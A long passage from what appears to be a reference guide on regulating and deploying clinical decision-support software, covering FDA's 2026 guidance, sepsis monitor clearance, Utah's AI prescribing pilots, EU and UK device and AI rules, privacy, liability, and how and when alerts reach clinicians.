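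The FDA treats software as a device if nobody can verify that its diagnostic advice comes from well-understood and accepted sources. Developers therefore have a stronger argument that a model is not a device if it retrieves current guidelines and shows the passages it used than if it answers from its training alone. A language model can write a convincing rationale for almost any recommendation, so the doctor needs the guideline and the patient's data to check its advice.

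### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace its 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The law firm Covington reports in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had attacked the 2022 version for going beyond the statute. Another firm, Frier Levitt, describes a more practical complaint that developers had to build "artificial choice" into their tools even when clinical guidelines pointed to a single best option.

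Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one selected answer instead of a list of options was a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that the new guidance drops this wording, although both versions hold that a specific output or directive fails the third condition. In the new version, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce its requirements ("enforcement discretion") if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the conditions. This is weaker than an exemption because the software still fails the third condition, and Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* warns that the FDA could change its mind. A hospital that signs a five-year contract for such a tool should therefore settle in advance what happens if it does.

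The 2022 version treated a risk score for a specific disease as a diagnostic output, which made the software a device. Some risk scores now also fall under the discretion policy, depending largely on how soon the predicted event might happen. The FDA pairs each acceptable tool with a similar one that it would still regulate. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA staff members Faruq and Deoras (2026) identify the condition that each regulated version fails.

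| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA still regulates | Condition failed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events | The same, for the next 24 hours | 4 |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | 4 |
| One care pathway for chronic low back pain | A pathway for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |
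| One antibiotic, chosen from symptoms and history | The same, with spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infection | 1 |

A score for readmission within 30 days, like the invented one earlier in this reference, falls in the wide gap between 24 hours and 90 days. Its makers could cite the transplant example, since a nurse who phones patients the next day has time to think. But the FDA also lists software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily measurements as a device, and gives urgency as one reason.

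The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate" or specify whether a guideline, the maker's experts or the doctor using the tool decides that only one option qualifies. Three antibiotics might be reasonable for the woman with the bladder infection, but if she is allergic to one and poor kidney function rules out another, only one is left. The number of appropriate options varies by patient, whereas legal status applies to the software as a whole. Taken literally, the policy would cover the model's advice for her but not for a patient with several appropriate options.

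One of the FDA's examples suggests a way to avoid this problem. It describes software that lists several possible diagnoses in some cases and gives a single one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A language model that lists treatments when several are reasonable, and gives just one when the others are ruled out, would be easier to defend than a model that always gives just one. The FDA doesn't specify how improbable the alternatives must be.

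The 2022 version dealt with urgent decisions under the third condition. Faruq and Deoras explain that the FDA has dropped urgency from that condition but still considers it under the fourth. The January correction removed leftover mentions of urgency. The discretion policy excuses software that fails only the third condition, so it does not cover a tool for urgent decisions, which now fails the fourth.

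The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. The agency says this bias can lead clinicians to follow bad advice or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. It argues that the bias gets worse when clinicians have to act fast, because they don't have enough time to consider other information. Researchers have tested automation bias in experiments with clinicians, but the FDA's guidance cites only a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support from an aeronautics institute.

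### Advice that nobody has time to review

Software that ranks drugs for depression can meet the fourth condition because the choice is not urgent, but the doctor may still be short of time. In its examples of acceptable software, the FDA says the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the evidence. Suppose it takes four minutes to read the patient data the software used, the summary of the studies and the warnings. A doctor who does this once at each of 11.8 appointments, the daily average in the primary care study described earlier, needs about 47 minutes a day, so many will read only the top line before prescribing.

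The software would still qualify, because the statute requires the maker to intend to make review possible but doesn't require anyone to carry it out. The FDA says that developers may "in some cases" need to test usability and should put the most important information first, but neither step gives the doctor more time.

There is a good argument that the rule still protects patients. It requires FDA review of urgent alarms, whose mistakes clinicians have the least chance of catching. It also gives makers a reason to disclose more about their tools. The FDA describes a tool, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is a device only because the maker tells doctors too little about its inputs, its test data and the reasons for each suggestion. If the maker supplied that information, the same software could fall outside the definition of a device. A specialist who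 reads the information may notice that the tool was never tested on patients like theirs.

Critics can reply that the rule favours vague outputs. A tool that lists five possible treatments faces less regulation than one that recommends the best of them. However, Kawamoto and colleagues found that systems recommending an action improved practice more often than systems that only gave an assessment. The 2026 policy reduces this problem for routine decisions, but a sepsis tool that gives a nurse instructions still faces more regulation than a page of sepsis guidelines.

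The more serious objection is that software outside the definition may reach patients without any regulator checking it. The fourth condition requires a description of test results but sets no minimum accuracy, so a maker could disclose poor results and still stay outside the definition. The assumption is that doctors will read the results and discount the advice. That is reasonable to expect of a specialist with time to spare, but much less so of a doctor with 12 patients to see. A hospital should therefore review the results centrally before launch so that each doctor doesn't have to do it at every visit.

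### What clearance took for one sepsis monitor

Bayesian Health, a company founded by Suchi Saria, sought FDA clearance for its sepsis monitor as a medical device. The agency received the application on 6 March 2025 and cleared the product on 30 April 2026, 420 days later (FDA, 2026). In a statement quoted by Healthcare Dive, Saria said the clearance followed more than a decade of research, validation and deployment.

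Bayesian Health used the 510(k) route for its monitor, in which a maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The comparison product was Sepsis ImmunoScore, which makes a single prediction from a blood culture order and 22 other inputs, for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. Bayesian Health's monitor uses 115 inputs and updates its prediction within an hour of new data arriving, for every adult in emergency or acute hospital care.

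The clearance letter and summary from the FDA (2026) describe a study of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. A computer first identified the patients who plainly did not have sepsis. Doctors then reviewed the remaining records and decided which patients had sepsis and when it began. They also checked a sample of the computer's decisions.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis that the monitor flagged | 185 of 233 (79.4%) |
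| Encounters without sepsis that it left unflagged | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) |
| Flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) |

Before the study, the company had set a target for each of the first two measures that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval be above 80%. The second measure met the target, with a lower end of 88.8%, but the first missed it, at 74.2%. With this number of sepsis cases, the monitor would have needed to flag about 85% of them to meet the target. The FDA still cleared the monitor based on the evidence as a whole, considering that sepsis was rarer among these patients than among those in the earlier product's study.

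If each flag takes staff five minutes, as assumed earlier for Epic's model, they would spend about 43 minutes for each correct one. The study also counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so a flag that appeared three hours after a doctor had ordered antibiotics could count as a success. Company officials describe the monitor as the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. The FDA's summary does not report how often it did this in the study. The monitor's inputs also include medicines, procedures and requests for specialist advice, which can reflect a clinician's suspicion.

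The company also had to test whether clinicians could understand and use the monitor, analyse its security, measure the effect of missing or slightly wrong inputs, and write a plan for monitoring accuracy after launch. Most published studies of prediction models leave this work out. As the maker of a device, the company must also run a formal quality system and report patient harm. The clearance does not include a pre-agreed plan for updating the model, so a significant change could require another application.

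Clearance did not require proof that fewer patients die. In an interview reposted as *Bayesian Health is doing sepsis AI* (2026), Saria called clearance "only the floor" and said outcomes won't improve unless clinicians change what they do.

### Sepsis models inside record systems

On 12 May 2026, Bayesian Health said its product was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive 510(k) clearance (Bayesian Health, 2026). The company makes the product, but its claim is easy to check against the FDA's public records. If the claim is true, Epic's two sepsis models did not have this clearance when hundreds of hospitals adopted them.

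The guidance has no exception for companies that sell record systems. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) explains that the Cures Act excludes electronic health record software only if it does not interpret or analyse the data for purposes such as diagnosis. A model that estimates the probability of sepsis interprets the data, and based on the FDA's example, a sepsis alert inside a record system looks like a device. A vendor might argue that it supplies only a score, and that the hospital trains the model, sets the threshold and turns on the alert. The hospital might then look like the maker.

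Clearance of Bayesian Health's monitor gives a hospital a public summary of the evidence and a company with a legal duty to report harm. Hospitals had independent studies of Epic's model, but the first large one appeared in 2021, three years after the first version's release. Clearance doesn't show that Bayesian Health's monitor is the more accurate product. Its results look better than those of Epic's second version at Michigan (60% sensitivity and 83% specificity), but the two studies had different patients and different rules for a correct alert, so nobody can rank the products from these figures.

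A tool without clearance is also easier to train on local data. Each hospital can fit Epic's second version to its own patients, whereas a cleared product has to stay close to the version the FDA reviewed. A hospital choosing between them should ask each vendor to state in writing whether it considers its tool a device and, if not, how the tool meets each of the four conditions.

### Disclosure and discrimination rules

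A separate federal rule covered predictive tools whether or not they were devices. ONC (2024), the office in the health department that certifies electronic health record systems, required vendors of certified systems that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score, to give users 31 facts about the tool from January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data used to train it, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

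Both duties are about to end. The office finalised their removal on 26 October 2026 in a rule called HTI-5. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule, published on 28 October, takes effect on 27 December, and the rest on 1 January 2027. The office had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification requirements and removed only 14, but it still removed the disclosure duty for AI, often called the "model card". Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports the office's reasons as a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

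The complaint about usefulness is partly right, since a busy nurse is unlikely to open a list of 31 facts during a shift. But the people who choose and monitor a hospital's tools need this information, and they can still ask for it in the contract. The FDA's fourth condition also gives vendors a reason to provide much of it, at least for software they want to keep outside the device definition. It gives them no such reason if the software fails another condition and the FDA takes no action.

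Hospitals and clinics that receive federal health funding have their own duties under a 2024 anti-discrimination rule, made under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, whether or not their decision-support tools are devices. From May 2025, it required them to make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. The rule does not ban those inputs. Age, for instance, is a legitimate predictor of sepsis, but a hospital should still check whether a sepsis tool misses more cases in one age group than in another. Hospitals should confirm the rule's current text, because the health department has been cutting back related requirements.

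That check is harder without the vendor's disclosures, and a small study may not give a clear answer. The FDA's summary reports no statistically significant differences in the Bayesian Health monitor's performance by race, gender, age or ethnicity. But with 233 sepsis cases in all, a group might include only 40. The margin of error for the share of cases caught in such a group would be about 12 percentage points either way, so a substantial difference could go undetected.

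### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah, some AI systems now prescribe without a clinician deciding first, so they are not decision-support tools in the sense used here. The company Doctronic began a pilot in January 2026 in which its AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A licensed clinician must have prescribed the drug originally. If the AI approves the renewal, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy, for a $4 fee.

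This fails the third and fourth conditions, because no professional receives a recommendation or reviews its basis before the patient gets the drug. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the pilot can run because Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the head of the agency that regulates the profession must also sign such a waiver. The *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) lasts 12 months.

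Physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If they find no errors in the first 250, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, using a 95% confidence limit. At that rate, 1,000 later renewals would include 12 errors. The physicians would see about one of them, possibly after the patient had collected the drug.

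Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter on 20 April 2026 asking for the pilot to be suspended. The state replied the next day in the *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), and the pilot continued. For a patient who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for years, a missed renewal may well be more dangerous than an automated one. Automated renewal is riskier if the patient's kidneys have got worse since the last visit and nobody has entered a new test result.

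In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI issues the first prescription, though only from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Finding no errors in the first 100 patients would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. That may be tolerable for acne creams, but a state extending the method to more dangerous drugs would need far more than 100 cases before removing the physician's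 approval.

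## Meeting European and British rules, privacy law and liability

The European Union regulates drug-interaction reminders as medical devices, even those that the United States exempts. In a 2017 case involving Philips France, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses. EU law has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. A European hospital should therefore assume that almost any tool giving advice about a particular patient is a device, and find out its class, which determines who checks it before sale.

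### How the EU classifies decision-support software

Under Rule 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), software's class depends on the harm that a decision based on its output could cause.

| What the decision could cause | Class | Who checks the device before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III | A notified body |
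| Serious deterioration or an operation | IIb | A notified body |
| Less serious harm | IIa | A notified body |
| The software informs no decision about diagnosis or treatment and monitors no bodily process | I | Usually the maker alone |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Because a decision-support tool is meant to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it will rarely fit in class I.

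A literal reading of Rule 11 would put a sepsis score in class III, because missed sepsis can kill. EU guidance is less strict because it also considers how much the output determines the decision. A score that steers the care of a critically ill patient but does not make the diagnosis would fall in class IIb. A language model that suggests an antibiotic for a simple bladder infection would probably be in class IIa. The class depends heavily on the maker's stated purpose, so a hospital should read that statement before it uses a tool on sicker patients than the maker intended.

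Under the older directive, makers could put much of this software in class I and certify it themselves. Some of those products may stay on sale until 31 December 2028 if their makers applied for certification in time and have not changed them significantly. A CE mark, which shows that a maker has declared its product compliant, may therefore rest on a much lighter check than the buyer expects. The hospital should ask which law the mark was issued under.

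### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies in addition to medical device law. It treats an AI device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most decision-support tools in class IIa and above.

Makers of high-risk systems must train and test them on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must look for biases that could harm people. For a sepsis model, that means checking whether the hospitals that supplied the data resemble those that will use it. The system must also log events automatically, and the hospital must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Someone investigating a death could use these logs to find out whether and when an alert appeared.

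The maker must supply instructions that state the tool's purpose, accuracy and known limits, including how well it works for particular groups where relevant. It must also design the tool so that a person can understand those limits, watch for automation bias and disregard the output. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties do not guarantee those people enough time, so the earlier estimate of staff hours belongs with the legal paperwork.

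### Which dates apply in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not yet bind makers or users of medical devices, because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to National Law Review, the law was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

| High-risk system | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
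| AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same new dates. Annex III includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, so a triage tool can appear on both lists, and its maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

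The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing systems, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, notified bodies that already assess devices can also assess high-risk AI under certain conditions. The Commission may also limit particular AI Act duties where device law protects patients equally well. Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The original Act required them to ensure that understanding, but the Omnibus weakened the duty.

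The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise device law and move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For most purposes, the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the laws covering those products are meant to add equivalent requirements later. Patients could end up with much the same protection under one set of rules instead of two, or with a gap in protection until those requirements are added. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would also amend the classification rules, so some software could change class.

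The Omnibus of July 2026 still treats medical devices as Section A products. August 2028 is the date to plan for until Parliament and the member states adopt the revision, but Rule 11 already applies.

### Britain's test programme and its 44 recommendations

Great Britain regulates devices under rules derived from the older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports on a commission that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up in September 2025. The commission found that makers have placed many AI products in Class I with no outside check, so the regulator knows little about their risks and benefits.

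The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The most novel is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would first be used under close supervision, and its maker would earn fuller authorisation by showing that it worked safely. The commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's life, public information on safety, and fines for makers who break the rules.

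UK ministers accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in the *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance does not change the law, so a hospital buying a tool in December 2026 must still use the old classes.

On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its test programme in which manufacturers work with the regulator to find out what evidence new kinds of AI device need. The new phase focuses on monitoring devices after launch and managing changes to them, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Hospitals should not treat a place in the Airlock as approval of the device.

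According to HTN, the MHRA does not regulate as a medical device any software that listens to consultations only to transcribe or summarise them, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. This no longer applies if the product starts to suggest diagnoses. Suppliers add features through software updates, so a hospital could end up using a medical device it never assessed.

### A language model on the hospital's own servers

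Privacy law can determine where a tool runs and what data it can read. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process health data only on listed grounds, such as providing care. Both GDPR and its American counterpart, HIPAA, let a hospital share patients' information with an outside company under a suitable contract, but they rule out pasting a patient's notes into a public chatbot that keeps conversations for training. Workum, van de Sande and colleagues (2025) overstate the restriction in *Bridging the gap*, a guide to introducing language models safely in health care, when they write that both laws forbid hospitals to disclose patients' information to the companies that host the models.

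A lawful contract can still be hard to arrange. A research project at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, commissioned a legal opinion on cloud-based models. *Legal aspects of using large language models in clinical practice* discusses the opinion and describes a complex legal position that hinders both research and use. Some of the requirements come from the laws of individual German states, so legal advice for Berlin may not apply in Munich.

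Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, avoided the problem by keeping patients' data on site. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that runs on the hospital's own server and opens inside its Epic record system. The model is Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released for anyone to download.

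When a doctor opens the assistant from a patient's record, Epic issues a token that limits the assistant to data the doctor may already see. The software gives the model the patient's age, sex, allergies, conditions, medicines and vaccinations, with a date for each clinical entry. It then adds as many as 20 signed documents, stopping at 50,000 characters, and can fetch the ten most recent relevant documents from Brussels' regional health network. Each answer lists the sources consulted. Before launch, the hospital completed the data-protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

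In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties had 482 conversations with the assistant. Eighteen of them (64%) used it daily, and five tried it but stopped. The hospital then opened it to physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it.

| Use | Pilot | Whole hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 29.2% | 36.8% |
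| Summarising records | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Diagnosis or other decision support | 25.1% | 11.0% |

These shares are approximate because Qwen itself sorted the conversations. In the pilot it was given only the opening message and an automatic title, so it would have missed questions about treatment from a doctor who began by asking for a summary. Even 11% is 1,643 conversations, enough that the hospital needs to know whether the advice was good.

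The average was about 14 conversations per person in five months. Griot and colleagues report that 54.6% of users returned at least weekly. That is respectable for an optional tool, but the percentage covers only those who tried the assistant, not all the hospital's clinicians.

Griot and colleagues deliberately did not measure patients' outcomes or time saved, because that would have needed a controlled trial. No one systematically checked whether the assistant's answers were right either. In one pilot conversation the assistant raised tuberculosis, which the team had not considered. In others it missed a patient's earlier chemotherapy and misread parts of a bleeding-risk score. It also overlooked pathology results because the hospital's data connection had not indexed them correctly. Users rated 5.8% of the eligible answers in the pilot and fewer than 1% afterwards, so the true error rate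 is unknown.

Saint-Luc could use the assistant without assessment by a notified body because EU device law lets health institutions make devices for their own use. The hospital notified the Belgian medicines agency and put the assistant in class IIa. That classification is debatable because doctors asked the assistant about anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding if the dose is wrong, and Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions with such consequences in a higher class. Because the device is in-house, no outside assessor checks the hospital's reasoning before launch.

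To use the in-house route, the hospital must also run a quality system, review its experience with the device and justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. That justification will get harder as vendors obtain approval for similar assistants. The hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity, so a second hospital that copied the design would have to take on the manufacturer's duties itself.

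Cost is another obstacle. Saint-Luc's server cost $400,000, although the hospital also uses it for coding and research. Griot and colleagues think smaller models could do many of the same tasks on hardware costing less than $50,000. A hospital that chooses a smaller model should repeat the tests on it, because only the privacy protection carries over automatically.

### Who answers when the advice is wrong

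Suppose a tool recommends a full dose of an anticoagulant for a woman without having received her latest kidney result. Her doctor accepts the dose, and she has a serious bleed.

In England, the patient would have to show that the doctor's care fell below what a responsible body of medical opinion would accept, and that this caused her injury. The tool's recommendation would be part of the evidence but would not excuse the doctor, who could have looked up her kidney function. If the doctor works for an NHS hospital, the hospital would be liable for the doctor's negligence. The hospital might also be at fault itself, for instance if it knew that results arrived late and switched the tool on anyway.

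Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* points out that AI has no legal personality, so an injured patient cannot sue the software but could sue its maker. English law makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it is unsettled whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

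Now suppose the tool had correctly warned that the dose was too high, and the doctor overrode it. An override is not negligent in itself, and the legal test is the same. But the log would show the warning's text and how quickly the doctor closed it. A doctor who wrote down a sensible reason is much easier to defend than one who dismissed the message unread. If nine in ten of these warnings had been false, the defence could argue that other responsible doctors ignored them too. The patient's lawyers might then ask why the hospital had left such an alert running.

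Virginia law compares the doctor with a reasonably prudent practitioner in the same specialty in that state. Both versions of the case would probably have similar results to those in England. A claim against the maker would be harder. Virginia has not adopted strict liability for defective products, so the patient would have to prove negligence or breach of warranty.

The American legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that existing law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who gives standard care is usually safe from liability, even if the tool correctly recommended something else, while one who follows unusual advice from a tool takes a legal risk if the patient is harmed. This protects patients from bad advice, but it also discourages doctors from following a tool when its advice is better than standard care. As these tools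 become part of ordinary practice, the legal standard may shift, and ignoring their advice may become the riskier choice.

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians described limited legal and organisational support for dealing with doubtful or wrong advice. In Britain, the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption. The commission's later recommendations included contracts that state which risks the maker controls and which the hospital controls. A hospital can agree such a contract without waiting for new law. For the anticoagulant tool, the contract could make the hospital responsible for sending kidney results promptly and the maker responsible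 for withholding a dose when the result is missing.

### Do the rules keep out the right tools?

Critics of these duties can point to delays. Surveys of notified bodies have found that certification under the EU regulation commonly takes more than a year, though the surveys cover all kinds of devices. The American sepsis monitor described earlier took 420 days to be cleared. If the readmission tool discussed earlier, which prevents 2.4 readmissions a week, had to wait the same 60 weeks for approval, one hospital would have 144 readmissions that it could have avoided.

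That calculation assumes the tool works. In the reviews behind Roshanov and colleagues' analysis, at most 31% of the trials that measured patients' health found a benefit. If only three tools in ten work, the expected loss from the delay falls to about 43 readmissions, and hospitals also avoid, during the delay, the staff time and errors that the other seven would cause. Whether the delay is worthwhile then depends on how well the review separates the tools that help from those that don't.

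Regulatory review may not reliably catch flawed tools. A reviewer who accepted Epic's definition of sepsis might have passed the company's first sepsis model. The case for review is therefore strongest when the reviewer questions what the maker chose to measure.

The direct cost of the AI Act may be modest. Estimates published with its first draft in 2021 put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these come to 5% to 9% of the system's value, before the cost of device certification. The same estimates put human oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for users, which looks far too low for a busy hospital. Checking Michigan's sepsis alerts would cost about €63,000 a year, assuming €40 an hour and the 4.3 hours a day calculated earlier. Most of that isn't really a cost of regulation, since somebody has to answer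 the alerts for the tool to be useful.

Fixed costs are a greater burden for small makers and small hospitals. Saint-Luc had lawyers, engineers and its own server, but a district hospital with none of these might have to wait for a commercial product.

Supporters reply that weak rules can also slow adoption. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that much innovation cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to evaluate and regulate AI. When the British commission called for evidence, 761 people and organisations replied, and HTN reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the present framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. The respondents were not a random sample, and their answers do not prove that better rules would speed up adoption.

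Staged authorisation might shorten the wait without giving up the regulator's check, but it moves part of that work to the first hospitals that use a product. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely at the scale now needed.

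## Choosing when the advice appears and how fast it must be

Once a hospital may lawfully use a tool, it has to decide when the advice will appear, who will receive it, and whether it should interrupt their work. A doctor who has told a mother that her child needs an antibiotic and sent them to the pharmacy won't easily call them back because of a message that appears a minute later. The same message might have changed the prescription if it had appeared before the doctor spoke to the mother.

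### Timing, recipients and interruptions

Each option in the table suits some decisions better than others, and a hospital can combine them.

| Option | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On request | Questions that clinicians know they have | Clinicians who are confident but wrong don't ask |
| Automatic | Errors and risks that clinicians haven't noticed | Many of the messages will be unnecessary |
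| Before the decision | Advice that takes a long time to produce or read | It leaves out anything that happens later |
| During the decision | Checks on what the clinician is about to do | It has to arrive within seconds |
| After the decision | Mistakes that somebody can still correct, such as a prescription the pharmacy hasn't filled | Somebody has to reverse a plan, perhaps in front of the patient |
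| To a doctor | Actions that need a doctor's authority | The doctor may be busy with another patient |
| To a nurse | Checks at the bedside | The nurse may have to find a doctor before treatment can start |
| To a central team | Uncommon events spread over many wards | The team doesn't know the patient and has to contact the ward |
| Interruptive | Serious harm that is likely unless somebody acts now | It stops other work, and frequent false alerts cause alert fatigue |
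| Not interruptive | Advice that can wait | Staff may never see it |

The right moment for an interruption depends on what the clinician is doing. If a patient's kidneys are failing, an interruptive alert makes sense when the doctor signs an order for a drug that the kidneys clear. An alert that appears when the doctor opens the record may interrupt someone who only wanted to read a letter. The CDS Hooks standard described earlier allows either trigger.

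Who receives alerts affects how much practice people get at answering them. If the University of Michigan's hospital shared its estimated 51 sepsis alerts a day among 100 ward nurses, each nurse would get about one every two days. A central nurse would answer all 51 and soon learn to recognise the usual false alarms. But a central nurse can't feel whether a patient's hands are cold, and has to reach somebody on the ward who can. One compromise is to send every alert to the central nurse, who interrupts the ward doctor only about patients whose records look worrying.

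Reviews of older decision-support tools differ on whether automatic advice works better than advice on request. Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried both with a language model.

### The version that clinicians had to ask

Penda's clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor but has had three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda first added rule-based reminders to its electronic health record in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, adherence to clinical guidelines rose from 40% to more than 90%, helped by other quality work at the same time. Clinical officers see almost every kind of condition, but the reminders covered only some common ones.

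In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on a visit. Clinicians requested feedback by pressing a button in the record and choosing the type they wanted, such as a short summary or a treatment plan. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of the answers and rated 85 better than neutral, 14 neutral and none harmful. The remaining visit had too few notes to judge.

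Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed the logs of 258,106 visits and found that use grew slowly, from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months of 2024, so the 60% figure probably comes from later. Clinicians rated only 31% of the answers, but gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up. Poor advice therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason they didn't use the tool.

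Interviews with staff suggest a better explanation. Some clinicians asked for advice only when a case seemed complex or unclear, and skipped it when they felt sure. MYCIN's developers had foreseen this problem. Obong’o and colleagues recommended that tool developers look for alternatives to making clinicians request advice.

Asking for advice also took time during the visit. Clinicians chose the short summary for 61% of requests and the comprehensive version for 15%. Slow internet connections caused delays, and OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) notes that requesting help interrupted the conversation with the patient. Even when clinicians asked, they often did not act on correct and usable advice.

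### Finding a moment when the plan can still change

Penda's second version, launched in January 2025, runs automatically. The team first tried running it when the clinician sent the patient to another part of the clinic, such as the laboratory or the pharmacy. The notes are nearly complete by then, so the model has plenty of information. But the clinician has often already explained the next steps to the patient, and in testing, clinicians found it uncomfortable to take back what they had just said.

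If the model runs too early, it may read a half-written note and recommend an examination that the clinician has done but not yet recorded. Penda chose to run the model when the clinician finishes typing in an important field and moves to another part of the screen. The model then reads everything in the visit record so far. The table shows what a clinician can still do at each of these points.

| Field the clinician has just left | What the clinician can still do |
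|---|---|
| Main complaint | Take a missing temperature or pulse |
| Clinical notes | Ask another question while the patient is in the room |
| Tests | Add or cancel a test before the patient goes to the laboratory |
| Diagnosis | Add a condition that the results show |
| Medicines | Remove an unnecessary antibiotic before the patient reaches the pharmacy |

In one visit, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The tool flagged that tonsillitis did not explain the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. The patient could then get treatment for it at the same visit.

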